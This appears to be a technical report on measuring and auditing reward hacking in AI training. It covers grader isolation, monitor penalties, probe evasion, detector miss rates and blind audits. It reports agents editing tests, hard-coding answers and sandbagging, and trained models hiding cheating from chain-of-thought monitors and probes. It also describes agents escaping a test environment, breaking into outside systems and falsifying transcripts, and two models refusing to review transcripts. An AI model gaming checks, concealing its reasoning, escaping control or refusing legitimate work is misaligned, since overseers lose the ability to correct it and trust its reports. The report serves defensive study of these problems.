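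The usual margins of error assume a sample size chosen in advance, so they don't hold if an auditor keeps checking the estimate and stops as soon as it looks low. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure that remains valid whenever the tester stops. They tried it on recorded sessions of coding agents, looking at failures in general instead of reward hacks. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish that this chance was below 10%.

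All these methods assume that the next find will come from the same source as the earlier ones. Böhme points out that a fuzzer's results apply only to inputs it could generate. An audit's 3% likewise applies only to the attacker's next find. If the model in training stumbles on exploits during ordinary work, as in EleutherAI's study, the figure describes a different search from the model's. Li and colleagues can correct for a test that uses a different mix of tasks, if the tester knows how the two mixes differ. Nobody has comparable figures for the difference between an attacker and a model in training.

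This problem is worse for a model more capable than the attacker. An exploit that is too hard for the attacker has a *p*ᵢ of zero and adds nothing to the sum above, so the estimate can fall to zero while the exploit remains available to the better model.

Training also changes the model continually, and it makes rewarded exploits more common. Li and colleagues explain that if the chance of a new failure could change arbitrarily between observations, estimating it would be "hopeless", because the past would contain no information about the future. Fuzzers change too, since they concentrate on inputs that have led to new behaviour. Böhme's estimates still held up well on six programs. But ten minutes into one test, a related forecast was that the fuzzer would soon have run 71.7% of the program's statements, and five minutes later it had run 83.3%.

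The estimate also depends on which flaws the auditor can recognise and how the auditor sorts them. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, notes that a fuzzer may trigger a serious security flaw without any tool noticing, and that the statistical guarantees do not cover such flaws. Sorting can matter just as much. If each of BenchJack's eight classes contained at least two of its 219 flaws, *f*₁ would be zero and the estimated chance of a new class would be 0%, only because the scheme has no ninth class. Narrower classes would give a higher figure. A low estimate is therefore a much weaker reason to stop searching than a high one is to continue.

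### Does isolating the grader make the list unnecessary?

Isolating the grader from the agent may remove the need to list exploits. If the agent can't reach the grader's files, memory or processes, it can't tamper with them, even by methods nobody has thought of. Isolation therefore blocks the planted test file, the slowed clock and the forged reward file alike. It is the strongest defence against unlisted exploits because it works however skilled or imaginative the attacker is. Wang and colleagues' results support this, since the benchmarks that held up after patching had good isolation, along with fixed scoring rules and strict handling of the agent's output.

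*Avalon-M1* treats everything inside the agent's container as untrusted. It keeps reference answers on a separate server, brings hidden tests into the container only to grade a submission, and enforces network rules from outside. However, it rejects isolation as a complete solution, because isolation limits what a submission can do while it runs but not what the submission contains. The table of compiler outputs, for example, would still work in a sealed container.

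Isolating the grader also doesn't help if it rewards the wrong thing. WebArena's text matching would accept the list of numbers wherever the grader ran. In another *Avalon-M1* task, agents had to write a graphics driver, and 93% of the visible tests of one function expected it to report an error. The three best-scoring drivers earned about 80% of their points by always reporting an error.

Agents can also exploit published or remembered answers. NetArena's answers are on the public web, and Wang and colleagues say "isolation cannot help" with that flaw. The *Avalon-M1* developers suspect that their model remembered the results of old cricket matches, because it won 61.8% of its bets in a simulated market where the expected rate was 57.5%. An LLM judge is vulnerable because it has to read the submission, including any instructions or flattery that the agent has put there.

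Some of these classes have general remedies of their own. To stop constant answers, the *Avalon-M1* developers changed the scoring so that trivial strategies earn about nothing. For tasks that involve telling valid inputs from invalid ones, they use

score = share of valid inputs accepted + share of invalid inputs rejected − 1

A program that accepts everything scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A program that rejects everything also scores zero, and one that guesses at random scores zero on average. Generating new test programs for every submission fully solves the problem of lookup tables. Neither the scoring rule nor new test programs would stop a submission that does most of the task properly but takes a shortcut on a case the tests don't cover.

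Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. In one *Avalon-M1* task, agents had to write a database server in Rust, and a sandbox was supposed to confine the finished program during grading. The sandbox couldn't start under the system's security settings, so the grader ran the program with full access to the file system and gave no warning. The developers found out when they examined a "Rust" server that only launched another server written in Python.

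## Does acting on audit findings leave the shortcuts that are hardest to find?

Acting on an audit's findings usually leaves fewer shortcuts, but a larger share of those that remain are kinds the audit can't detect. This shift happens even if the model never adapts to the audit. If the audit's result also affects the model's reward, training can teach the model new ways to avoid detection.

### What removal leaves behind

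Suppose 250 runs in a batch contain shortcuts that satisfied the grader. Of these, 200 contain a kind of shortcut that an audit catches 90% of the time, and the other 50 contain a kind it never catches. The developer cancels the reward for every shortcut the audit finds, then audits the remaining runs again. For the table, we assume the second audit catches 90% of the detectable shortcuts that the first one missed.

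| | Detectable shortcuts | Undetectable shortcuts | Total | Undetectable share | Number the next audit would find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any audit | 200 | 50 | 250 | 20% | 180 |
| After one audit | 20 | 50 | 70 | 71% | 18 |
| After two audits | 2 | 50 | 52 | 96% | about 2 |

Auditing is worthwhile because the first audit cuts the total number of shortcuts by 72%. Without it, training would reinforce 180 more shortcuts, and the number of undetectable ones would be the same. But a developer who tracks only how many shortcuts each audit finds would see that number fall from 180 to 18 to about 2, and might wrongly conclude that hardly any remained.

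Fixing the flaw that made the detectable shortcut possible would be better still, because it would remove the reward for the 20 uses that the first audit missed as well as the 180 it found. Only 50 shortcuts would then remain, all of them undetectable.

Cancelling some rewards can also strengthen the training signal for the shortcuts that remain undetected. Suppose sixteen attempts at a task produce twelve failures, which earn a reward of 0, and three detectable shortcuts and one undetectable shortcut, which each earn 1. The average reward is 4/16, so the undetectable shortcut scores 0.75 above average. If the developer sets the reward for the three detectable shortcuts to 0, the average drops to 1/16 and the undetectable shortcut scores 0.94 above it. An honest solution in the same group would gain just as much, but the model may not find one if the task is very hard.

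*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) raises a related concern about OpenAI's own training. OpenAI used a monitor's flags to decide which flaws in its training environments to fix, so hacks that the monitor missed could gradually become more common. The researchers thought this selection pressure was very small and had found no evidence that it had an effect.

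### Penalising visible intent

The pressure is much stronger when the monitor's verdict is part of the reward. Baker and colleagues found that a monitor caught 95% of uses of two widespread hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning and 60% when it saw only actions and outputs, a gap like the one in Terminal Wrench. They then trained a model against such a monitor to see what would happen.

Each agent had to repair small codebases. The instructions prohibited editing the tests, but the agent could still edit them, and the researchers counted a run as cheating if it passed only because of such edits. GPT-4o read the agent's reasoning but not its actions. One agent earned its reward by passing the tests, while another also had to avoid being flagged by GPT-4o.

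At first, the penalty made the agent more capable without making it cheat more. Throughout training, the penalised agent produced more honest solutions than the unpenalised one. It also ended up cheating less, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and GPT-4o, which monitored its reasoning, detected almost none of the cheating. The agent would write sensible reasoning about how to fix the code and then change a test to make it pass. It had escaped only this monitor, because anyone who compared the test files with the originals would still have caught the change.

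Later experiments show that a penalty can either remove misbehaviour or hide it. Hochberg (2026) reviews several of them in *Fixed or just hidden?*. In one, models trained against a less accurate lie detector evaded it and deceived in more than 85% of their responses, while those trained against a more accurate one responded honestly. In another, Anthropic penalised blatant reward hacks during training, which prevented both the hacks and the wider misbehaviour that had followed from them.

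Hochberg also reanalysed 266 published training runs in which models could earn reward by writing code that passed one visible test. All 266 included a penalty from a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In 21 of 29 further runs without the penalty, the model's pass rate was over 30 percentage points higher on the visible test than on the full set of tests. With the strongest penalty, the gap was that large in only 13 of 90 runs. The penalty therefore seems to have helped, but the probe's scores were a poor guide to which models had improved. Of the 119 penalised runs that ended with a low probe score, 75 still had a gap of more than 10 points.

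### Monitors whose errors a model can learn

The most detailed comparison of monitors is in Wong, Engels and Nanda's *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026). They built three environments in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, learned to hack without being prompted to.

| Environment | Intended task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve programming problems | Overwrite the function that runs the tests |
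| Medical chat | Agree with a physician's reference answer | Agree with the patient's suggested diagnosis, even if it is wrong |
| Biography | Write a detailed and accurate paragraph about a historical figure | Add many facts, including false ones |

Wong and colleagues did most of their experiments in the coding environment and trained the model ten times in each setting. They penalised runs flagged by either a probe or an LLM judge, Qwen3 235B. Most training runs still ended in reward hacking.

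They also simulated monitors with 90%, 70% or 50% accuracy by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. A model can't learn to exploit these errors because they follow no pattern. The 90% and 70% versions suppressed hacking at least as well as realistic monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. Wong and colleagues conclude that a monitor's robustness may matter more than its accuracy.

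The rewards show why a monitor with random errors can work. Passing the tests earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and a flag cost 3. When hacking usually emerged, the model could solve about 35% of the problems. With a 90%-accurate monitor, the expected rewards were roughly

hacking = 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

honest attempt = 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

By this calculation, honest attempts earn more reward as long as the monitor is at least 83% accurate. A simulated monitor stays at 90% throughout training, but a real one can start above the threshold and fall below it. In three training runs, the judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. A 70%-accurate monitor is already below the threshold, so it may have looked good partly because the realistic monitors did so badly.

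The model evaded the probe in two stages. It first learned hacks that the probe would have missed from the start, much as filtering leaves behind the hacks that can't be detected. Once hacking was common, training changed the model's internal activity so that the probe missed text it would have flagged in the original model.

The model more often surrounded its hacks with innocent-looking text when it was trained against the judge. It added an explanation after the code in 5% of hacks without monitoring and in 29% with it. Three other judges not used in training also became 30% to 34% less accurate, so replacing the judge afterwards would not have solved the problem. The judges had all performed similarly before training, but the more capable ones held up better when Wong and colleagues trained the model against them.

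Discarding flagged runs instead of penalising them gives the model less information about the monitor. With the probe, this prevented the change in internal activity, but the model still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start. With the judge, discarding runs did not help. Weak penalties failed to stop hacking, and at the strongest setting, 40% of the training runs ended with a model that gave only wrong answers.

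Wong and colleagues used these lessons to improve the monitors in the other two environments. They made the monitors flag more runs, added easier tasks, used a stronger judge, and discarded the runs that the probe flagged. In medical chat, both monitors then reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biography environment, the judge eliminated hacking, but the probe reduced it only slightly. The probe caught 68% of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged while the model trained.

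These results come from one small model that wrote no reasoning, in environments where the researchers already knew the shortcut. A larger model might find subtler ways to evade a monitor, though a developer could also use a stronger monitor.

### Why hard tasks encourage concealment

Even without a monitor, only 60% of training runs on Wong and colleagues' easiest set of coding problems ended in reward hacking, compared with all runs on the hardest set. Hochberg's mathematical model of penalties suggests that difficulty also affects whether a penalty leads to honesty or concealment.

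In the model, a completed task earns a reward of 1, and a developer withholds the reward from any cheating that a monitor detects. The monitor detects open cheating with probability *d*ₒ and concealed cheating with a lower probability, *d*ₖ. Honest work on a solvable task costs the agent *e*, cheating costs *k*, and concealment costs a further *c*. The expected payoffs are

open cheating = 1 − *d*ₒ − *k*

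concealed cheating = 1 − *d*ₖ − *k* − *c*

honest work on a solvable task = 1 − *e*

giving up on an impossible task = 0

Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating, and that *e* is 0.2, *k* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.1. Open cheating yields 0.05, concealed cheating 0.65 and honest work 0.8. The penalty therefore makes honest work the best choice on tasks that the agent knows it can solve. On an impossible task, concealed cheating yields more than giving up unless the monitor catches more than 85% of it. If the agent is unsure whether it can solve the task, concealed cheating yields more than honest work once the agent thinks there is more than a 19% chance that the task is impossible.

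A developer can remove the advantage of concealment by fixing the flaw, so that cheating earns nothing whether or not anyone detects it. The developer can also reward the agent for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, but must then check some of the reports, because an agent might call a solvable task impossible to avoid the work. In Hochberg's simulations, this reward worked more reliably when it was in place before the penalty. Nobody has measured the model's costs and detection rates in real language-model training, so the model can't predict how often concealment will occur.

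Warning an agent about a monitor doesn't necessarily make it conceal its cheating. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks with one test altered so that no correct solution could pass. Claude cheated on 22 of 60 tasks, but on only 8 when the prompt said that an AI reviewer would check the transcript for cheating. A plain instruction not to write special cases for the tests reduced the number to 1. Claude also didn't move its remaining cheating to a channel that the prompt falsely described as unrecorded, though this finding rests on only four cases. The study changed only the prompt, and the model might behave differently after many rounds of training against the reviewer.

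### When can rare audits deter cheating?

A developer that can't audit every run might audit a few at random and impose a large penalty when it finds cheating. The economists Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyse when this would work. In their model, an agent chooses whether to break the rules and how much effort to put into concealing it. Rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives concealment, the agent can't learn in advance which runs will be audited, and the penalty can be larger than the reward for the task.

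Let *G* be the agent's gain from breaking the rules, *C* the cost of concealing it, *D* the chance that an audit detects the concealed violation, and *F* the penalty. In a simplified version of the model, the audit deters the agent if the chance of an audit is at least

(*G* − *C*)/(*D* × *F*)

for every method of concealment available to the agent.

Suppose the gain from cheating is 1, the penalty is 1,000, and an audit detects an unconcealed violation half the time. Auditing 0.2% of runs is enough to offset the gain. If concealment uses up 0.4 of the gain and lowers the chance of detection to 1%, the developer has to audit 6% of runs. If the same 0.4 erases the evidence completely, *D* is zero and the agent keeps a gain of 0.6 regardless of the audit rate or the penalty. The developer would have to protect the evidence, make concealment use up more of the gain, or reduce the gain itself,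 such as by giving credit for stopping.

The size of the penalty matters too. If an agent caught cheating loses only its reward of 1, even auditing every run won't deter a violation that the audit detects half the time. Under that penalty, trying to cheat on an impossible task is never worse than stopping, because stopping earns nothing and the attempt itself doesn't reduce the agent's reward. If the agent can find out which runs will be audited, it can behave well in those and cheat in the rest. When audits are very rare, it can cheat in nearly every run.

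More auditing can also lower the share of remaining violations that the developer catches. Some agents stop cheating, but those that continue have more reason to hide it. Cheating could therefore fall a lot even when the catch rate is low, so a developer can't judge the audits by that rate alone.

The model assumes an agent that understands the rules and weighs its options, but an AI in training learns from the rewards it receives. If a developer audits one run in 500, most groups of sixteen attempts will contain no audited run. The penalty may also have less effect than its size suggests, because many versions of GRPO divide each attempt's score by the spread of scores in its group. If fifteen attempts earn the same reward and the sixteenth receives a penalty, its normalized score is about −3.9 whether the penalty is 10 or 1,000.

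### Records that an agent can alter

Gans and Holden apply their model to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident showed that an agent's records may not be independent of the agent. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they called "often-unreliable".

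OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors read, and Gans and Holden note that evidence of the main violation survived. Hochberg notes that the incident doesn't establish that training against a monitor had taught the agents to falsify records. But an auditor who relies on a transcript needs to know whether the agent could have changed it.

One remedy is to keep the record somewhere the agent can't reach. Ghosh's system records every action in a log that is written and signed outside the agent's sandbox. In a scripted demonstration, altering the agent's own transcript hid two actions from a simple keyword check, but the signed log still contained them. The log still has to be interpreted. An LLM judge caught all 55 cheats in Ghosh's main tests of three Claude models, while fixed rules applied to the signed log caught 27.

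### Should a detector be used for training or only for measurement?

A detector that affects the reward can prevent training from reinforcing the shortcuts it catches, but its later results become harder to interpret. If flags fall from 5% of runs to 1%, the model may be cheating less, or it may be cheating in ways the detector misses. A detector used only for measurement avoids this problem, but training may keep rewarding the shortcuts it finds.

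OpenAI uses some of its detectors only for measurement. According to Hochberg, when the company's misalignment monitors flag a run, it keeps the run in training and leaves the rewards unchanged, because a penalty might encourage concealment. This policy would reinforce all 250 shortcuts in the example unless the developer fixed the environments first. OpenAI is also expanding its task graders to judge how an agent completed its work, and those verdicts could affect the reward. Xiaomi's developers, by contrast, cancelled the reward for every hack their AI grader confirmed.

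A developer can decide separately for each detector whether to cancel rewards based on what it finds. This is fairly safe with a check for altered test files, because the model can't pass the check by describing its actions differently, though it may still learn some other shortcut. It is riskier with a monitor that reads the model's reasoning, because the model can change what it writes and keep cheating. Baker and colleagues suggest not penalizing the reasoning in this way, even if the resulting model is somewhat less capable.

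Hochberg also recommends keeping an independent monitor out of training and comparing its flags with those of the training monitor. Suppose 5% of runs contain concealed cheating. If the training monitor catches 20% of those runs and the independent monitor catches 60%, they would flag 1% and 3% of all runs, and the developer could see from the difference that something was wrong. This works only if the independent monitor is better at detecting concealed cheating and the two have similar false-positive rates. The judges that Wong and colleagues kept out of training still lost much of their accuracy, so the independent monitor should rely on different evidence from the training monitor. Developers should also not use it to choose which version of a model to release, because they would then favour versions that evade it.

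Keeping a detector's evidence out of training also takes care. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The error also affected two other Claude models and went unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic had intended to keep this reasoning separate from the reward, so a developer's stated policy isn't enough to show that a monitor's evidence is independent of training.

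## How can anyone measure what an audit misses?

Calculating an audit's miss rate requires a list of the shortcuts it should have found. Most such lists contain only shortcuts that some detector has already flagged, so the calculation leaves out any shortcut that every detector missed.

Suppose a batch of runs contains 100 shortcuts. An LLM judge flags 60 of them, and other detectors bring the total to 70. People review every flagged run, confirm those 70, and use them as the list. The judge's measured sensitivity is 60/70, or 86%, although its true sensitivity is 60%. In general,

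measured sensitivity = true sensitivity / share of all shortcuts on the list

If the judge is the only detector, the list contains exactly what the judge found, so the judge's measured sensitivity is 100% however many cases it misses. Medical researchers call this verification bias, which arises when only patients who test positive get the definitive examination, so nobody learns how many of the others were ill. False alarms are much easier to count because somebody reviews every flagged run.

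### What the judges missed in EvilGenie

Gabor and colleagues faced this difficulty when they compared detectors on EvilGenie, their set of 154 programming problems. They ran three commercial coding agents and flagged a solution if any of five LLM judges classified it as a hack, if it passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, or if the agent had changed the test files. A person then made the final decision. The team reviewed 27 cases by hand, including some solutions that passed every test but that GPT-5 had rated as doubtful.

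The table shows the errors five models made when judging 308 solutions by two of the agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. Nine of the 154 problems were "ambiguous", meaning the tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem's description.

| Judge | False alarms on the 290 clear solutions | Misses on the clear solutions | False alarms on the 18 ambiguous solutions | Misses on the ambiguous solutions |
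|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Three of the judges caught every confirmed hack on the clear problems, but the paper's breakdown puts only four of the two agents' 12 confirmed hacks there. A judge that missed half of all such hacks would still catch all four one time in sixteen. Two of the four also failed the visible tests, so they would have received no reward in training.

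The ambiguous problems produced more hacks and more disagreement. In one, a program receives a number and must find any pair of numbers that meets certain conditions. For an input of 1, any positive whole number paired with 1 is correct, but the test accepts only 20250126 and 1. An agent can hardly pass without hard-coding that answer, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it should do so. Codex hard-coded answers to four of the nine ambiguous problems, Claude Code to three, and Google's Gemini CLI to two.

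Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem whose test was incorrect. The judges did not see the tests, so a program written to match the wrong answer looked like an honest mistake. Some of the false alarms were equally debatable. In one, the agent calculated the right answer and then hard-coded the number of decimal places the test expected.

The miss rate depends on whether heuristic solutions, which use a rule of thumb that works on many inputs but not all, count as shortcuts. For example, one of Claude's programs worked out the answer properly for inputs up to 3 and printed 0 for anything larger. On the clear problems, Codex and Claude together produced eight doubtful solutions that passed all the visible tests: two hacks and six heuristics. The hidden tests rejected both hacks but only three of the heuristics, so they missed 0 out of 2 shortcuts if heuristics don't count and 3 out of 8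 if they do. Gabor and colleagues put heuristics in a separate category because an agent that can't solve a problem may be offering its best effort, but a training algorithm would still have rewarded them.

All these figures assume that none of the unflagged solutions were hacks. Gabor and colleagues state this openly and explain that there were too many to review by hand. They checked some and thought it unlikely that a bad solution could pass every test and get past the judge. That is plausible for short programs with obvious hacks. But the three heuristics that passed every test were found only because GPT-5 had flagged them, and nobody would have counted a similar one that GPT-5 accepted.

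Reviewing a random sample of unflagged runs avoids the assumption, but it takes a lot of work when shortcuts are rare. In the hypothetical batch of 10,000 runs near the start of this report, the audit caught 87 shortcuts and left 13 among 9,418 unflagged runs. Someone who reviewed 500 of those at random would have about a 50% chance of finding no shortcuts, in which case the audit would appear to have caught everything. Finding one would imply about 19 misses in all and a sensitivity of 82%, while finding two would imply about 38 misses and 70%. The reviewer also has to recognise each shortcut, which may be impossible if it leaves the same evidence as honest work.

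### Larger collections of labelled runs

METR built a much larger collection, called MALT, from runs of its own evaluations. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models, including 103 in which a model hacked the task without being prompted to. METR found these hacks by looking for odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and having models classify transcripts. It then reviewed every one by hand.

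People also reviewed 1,014 transcripts and confirmed that they were benign. METR presumes that another 8,229 are benign but estimates that 6% of those labels, or about 494, are wrong. The errors could involve any behaviour that METR labels, including giving up early. If a fifth of them were reward hacks, the collection would contain about 99 unlisted hacks, nearly as many as the 103 listed ones.

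METR tested its monitors only on the reviewed transcripts to keep those errors out of its results. Its best monitor caught 87% of the hacks in them at a false-positive rate of 5%, but it may do worse on other hacks, because runs that contain the word "exploit" or an impossible score are easier both for METR to find and for a monitor to recognise. METR warns that its natural examples are few and lack variety, and that strong results on the dataset are neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

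The choice of examples may also explain why studies disagree about how much a monitor needs the agent's reasoning. In Terminal Wrench, Bercovich and colleagues' judge caught far fewer hacks without the reasoning. But METR found that the reasoning made little difference for reward hacks, probably because a hack has to appear in the agent's code or other output. The hacks that METR found through odd scores may have been especially easy to see in the code.

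Hall and Thompson repeated METR's tests in October 2026 with two of the original models and three newer ones: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. At the same false-positive rate, the strongest auditors now caught nearly all the reward hacks and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts.

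The auditors still missed some trickier cases. Hall and Thompson know about these misses only because people had already labelled the runs, so better results on METR's list don't show that the newer auditors would find hacks METR's staff overlooked. Part of the dataset has also been public since October 2025, so newer models may have seen it in training.

The more Hall and Thompson tried to catch every problem, the more false alarms they had to review. They conclude that these auditors aren't suitable where nearly every case matters, but are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is. That estimate still depends on the miss rate. If an auditor catches 50% of the hacks in a new batch and someone assumes it catches 95%, their estimate will be about half the true figure, even after they remove every false alarm.

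### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

Researchers can identify true shortcuts without a detector by setting tasks that have no honest solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took coding tasks from the benchmarks LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and changed the tests to contradict the written description. In one task, the correct count is 2 but the altered test expects 3. The agents were told to follow the description and leave the tests alone, so any run that passed must have violated the description.

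The researchers had a language model write the altered tests. For SWE-bench, they discarded any test that the original correct patch or an empty patch could still pass. In one set of altered SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76%. Some of its methods were elaborate. For example, when a test required one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 created a type of object that compared as equal to every string.

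Zhong and colleagues then asked two Claude models to pick out the cheating from the transcripts.

| Source of the impossible tasks | Cheating runs | Share that the monitors caught |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (short, self-contained problems) | 193 | 86–89% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude Sonnet 4 as monitor | 2,371 | 42–50% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude Opus 4 as monitor | 2,371 | 57–65% |

EvilGenie's problems also came from LiveCodeBench, so the near-perfect results there may be weak evidence about audits of larger codebases. In one SWE-bench run, an agent had to replace two outdated setting names in Django, a web framework. It first wrote code that preferred the new names, as the description required. After a test failed, it changed the code to prefer the old names, citing "backward compatibility". Opus 4, the monitor, accepted this explanation and passed the run as honest.

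The monitors also flagged some runs on the original, unaltered tasks. Zhong and colleagues reviewed some of these apparent false alarms and found that most were real cheating. So when a new auditor's results differ from an old list, it is worth rereading the runs before counting the differences as errors.

Impossible tasks leave out some of the shortcuts that are hardest to find, such as copied bug fixes. A copied fix can be identical to an honest one, but neither would pass an impossible task, so a monitor's results on these tasks can't show whether it would detect copying. The tasks also cover only one kind of cheating, exploiting tests. Not every pass is a violation, either. When the researchers hid the tests, a few runs still passed, mostly because the agent had written a solution flexible enough to handle unexpected tests.

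A model may also cheat differently when the task is possible. Gabor and colleagues compared their nine ambiguous problems with a similar set from ImpossibleBench. GPT-5 cheated 44% of the time on the ambiguous problems and about 0% on the ImpossibleBench set, while Claude Sonnet 4 cheated 33% and about 5% of the time. The samples are tiny, but Gabor and colleagues suggest that models may be more willing to hard-code an answer that is correct but arbitrary than one that is wrong.

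### Environments with planted exploits

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, kept the tasks possible and planted exploits in them. In 21 text games, they gave the agent a simulated file system to explore. Some games have a hidden file that contains the answer, and others have a deliberate bug in their source code. For example, one version of Wordle accepts a guess that is too short and fills in the missing letters correctly. In two-player games, the agent can find its opponent's instructions or a file that lets it insert text into what the opponent reads.

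Software records every action and automatically flags any use of a planted exploit, so no judge has to interpret the run. Roth and colleagues tested 12 models in sessions of three games, with the model remembering earlier games. The share of sessions with at least one hack, averaged over the four types of exploit, ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. A model's rate for one exploit poorly predicted its rate for another. For example, GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of sessions but opened the hidden answer in only 10%.

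Roth and colleagues used the flags to compare how often models hack, but a researcher could also use them to test an audit, by giving an auditor the transcripts without the flags and counting how many hacks it found. The count would have to allow for repeated hacks within a session. In one experiment with sessions of ten Wordle games, a model that had hacked once almost always did so again, so ten hacked games from one session are closer to one example than to ten.

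The automatic flags cover only the exploits that the designer planted. If the original game has a bug, an agent could exploit it without raising a flag, and an auditor who noticed would appear to have made a mistake. Roth and colleagues therefore assume that the original environment is clean, so their method is a poor fit for complex environments with existing bugs. An agent may also open a hidden file out of curiosity, or trigger a bug by accident because it doesn't understand the rules, though the accident still matters for a training audit if it earns a reward.

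### Blind tests

An auditor who knows that a test contains a hack will look harder than usual. To avoid this, in a blind test one team plants a behaviour and another investigates without knowing what it is, or whether there is anything to find. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a model it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. It first taught the model about errors in reward models, which score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit those errors. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* explains that planting the objective gave the organisers a clear standard for judging the investigators' reports.

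Blind tests can expose failures that an audit's own results would not. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably tell these sandbagging models from the benign ones. Methods that relied only on the models' outputs failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker models so well. Rosu and Wang cite AuditBench, in which auditing systems used by developers largely failed against models trained to resist them.

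These tests covered whole models rather than individual runs, and five models are too few for a precise miss rate. A developer could adapt the idea by planting known shortcuts in the runs it sends for audit. The results would apply to shortcuts that the planting team could think of and make convincing. They may also overstate how much audits catch if planting leaves traces. For example, Anthropic explicitly taught its model about the errors it would exploit, while a model that finds a shortcut by trial and error may have no knowledge of it for an investigator to draw out.

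### Do prompted hacks resemble those learned in training?

Researchers often test audits on hacks that they requested or wrote, because it can be hard to make a model learn hacks on demand during training. EleutherAI turned to fine-tuning on ready-made exploits after its attempts with reinforcement learning made little progress. Synthetic examples can also include more kinds of hack. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) introduces a synthetic test set with 54 kinds of hack in coding tasks. Leading models had much more trouble detecting hacks that depend on the meaning of the task than those visible in the form of the code. The average miss rate on such a test therefore depends on the proportion of each type that its designers include.

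The available comparisons suggest that prompted hacks are easier to detect than hacks that arise during training. The monitors in the work Kezendirane cites and Wong and colleagues' probe for the biography task both performed poorly on the second kind.

EleutherAI's study of rare exploits also found a difference in the reasoning. The study used openings from two sources, other models prompted to cheat and a copy of the model fine-tuned on exploits. The openings from the other models were less like what the model would have written itself, and they led to fewer exploits.

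A monitor can stay accurate on old examples while missing new ones. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) describes monitors that read a model's internal activity and influence its reward. The researchers ran the same 553 labelled responses through the model before training and at two later points. After the model was trained against the monitors, they still flagged nearly all the hacks in these responses, with few false alarms, a better result than for Wong and colleagues' probe. But according to the paper, this test measures whether the monitors recognise hacks in text supplied by the researchers, not whether they detect hacks in new responses that the trained model writes.

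The method of generating examples can matter more than the choice of monitor. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that one monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them.

Making a test more realistic may help, although it doesn't always change what the model does. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave an automated auditor real codebases, tool definitions and system prompts to use in its tests for reward hacking. The tests' score for passing as real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of hacking did not change significantly. A developer could also test an audit on confirmed hacks from its own earlier training runs. These would at least have arisen naturally, but they would again include only hacks that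 someone had recognised.

### Estimating misses from overlap

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. This method, called capture–recapture, can also estimate how many shortcuts two detectors have both missed, even when there is no complete list of shortcuts.

Suppose an LLM judge that reads the final code finds 60 shortcuts and held-out tests find 50, with 40 in common. The judge caught 40 of the 50 that the tests found, so its sensitivity appears to be 80%. If its 60 finds are 80% of all the shortcuts, the total is 75. The general formula is

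estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = (60 × 50) / 40 = 75

Together, the detectors found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70 different shortcuts, which leaves an estimated 5 that both missed.

Now suppose the batch contains another 40 shortcuts, all of them correct patches copied from the web. The code looks normal and passes the held-out tests, so neither detector can find them. The counts are still 60, 50 and 40, so the estimate is still 75. But the true total is now 115, and the detectors have missed 45 shortcuts instead of 5.

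The estimate can be badly wrong even when both detectors have some chance of finding every shortcut. The formula assumes that the shortcuts one detector finds are no more likely than the rest to be found by the second detector. But detectors, like the graders discussed earlier, often make the same mistakes. The table shows two detectors that each catch 90% of obvious shortcuts and 20% of subtle ones, with independent errors within each group.

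| | Obvious shortcuts | Subtle shortcuts | All shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 100 | 100 | 200 |
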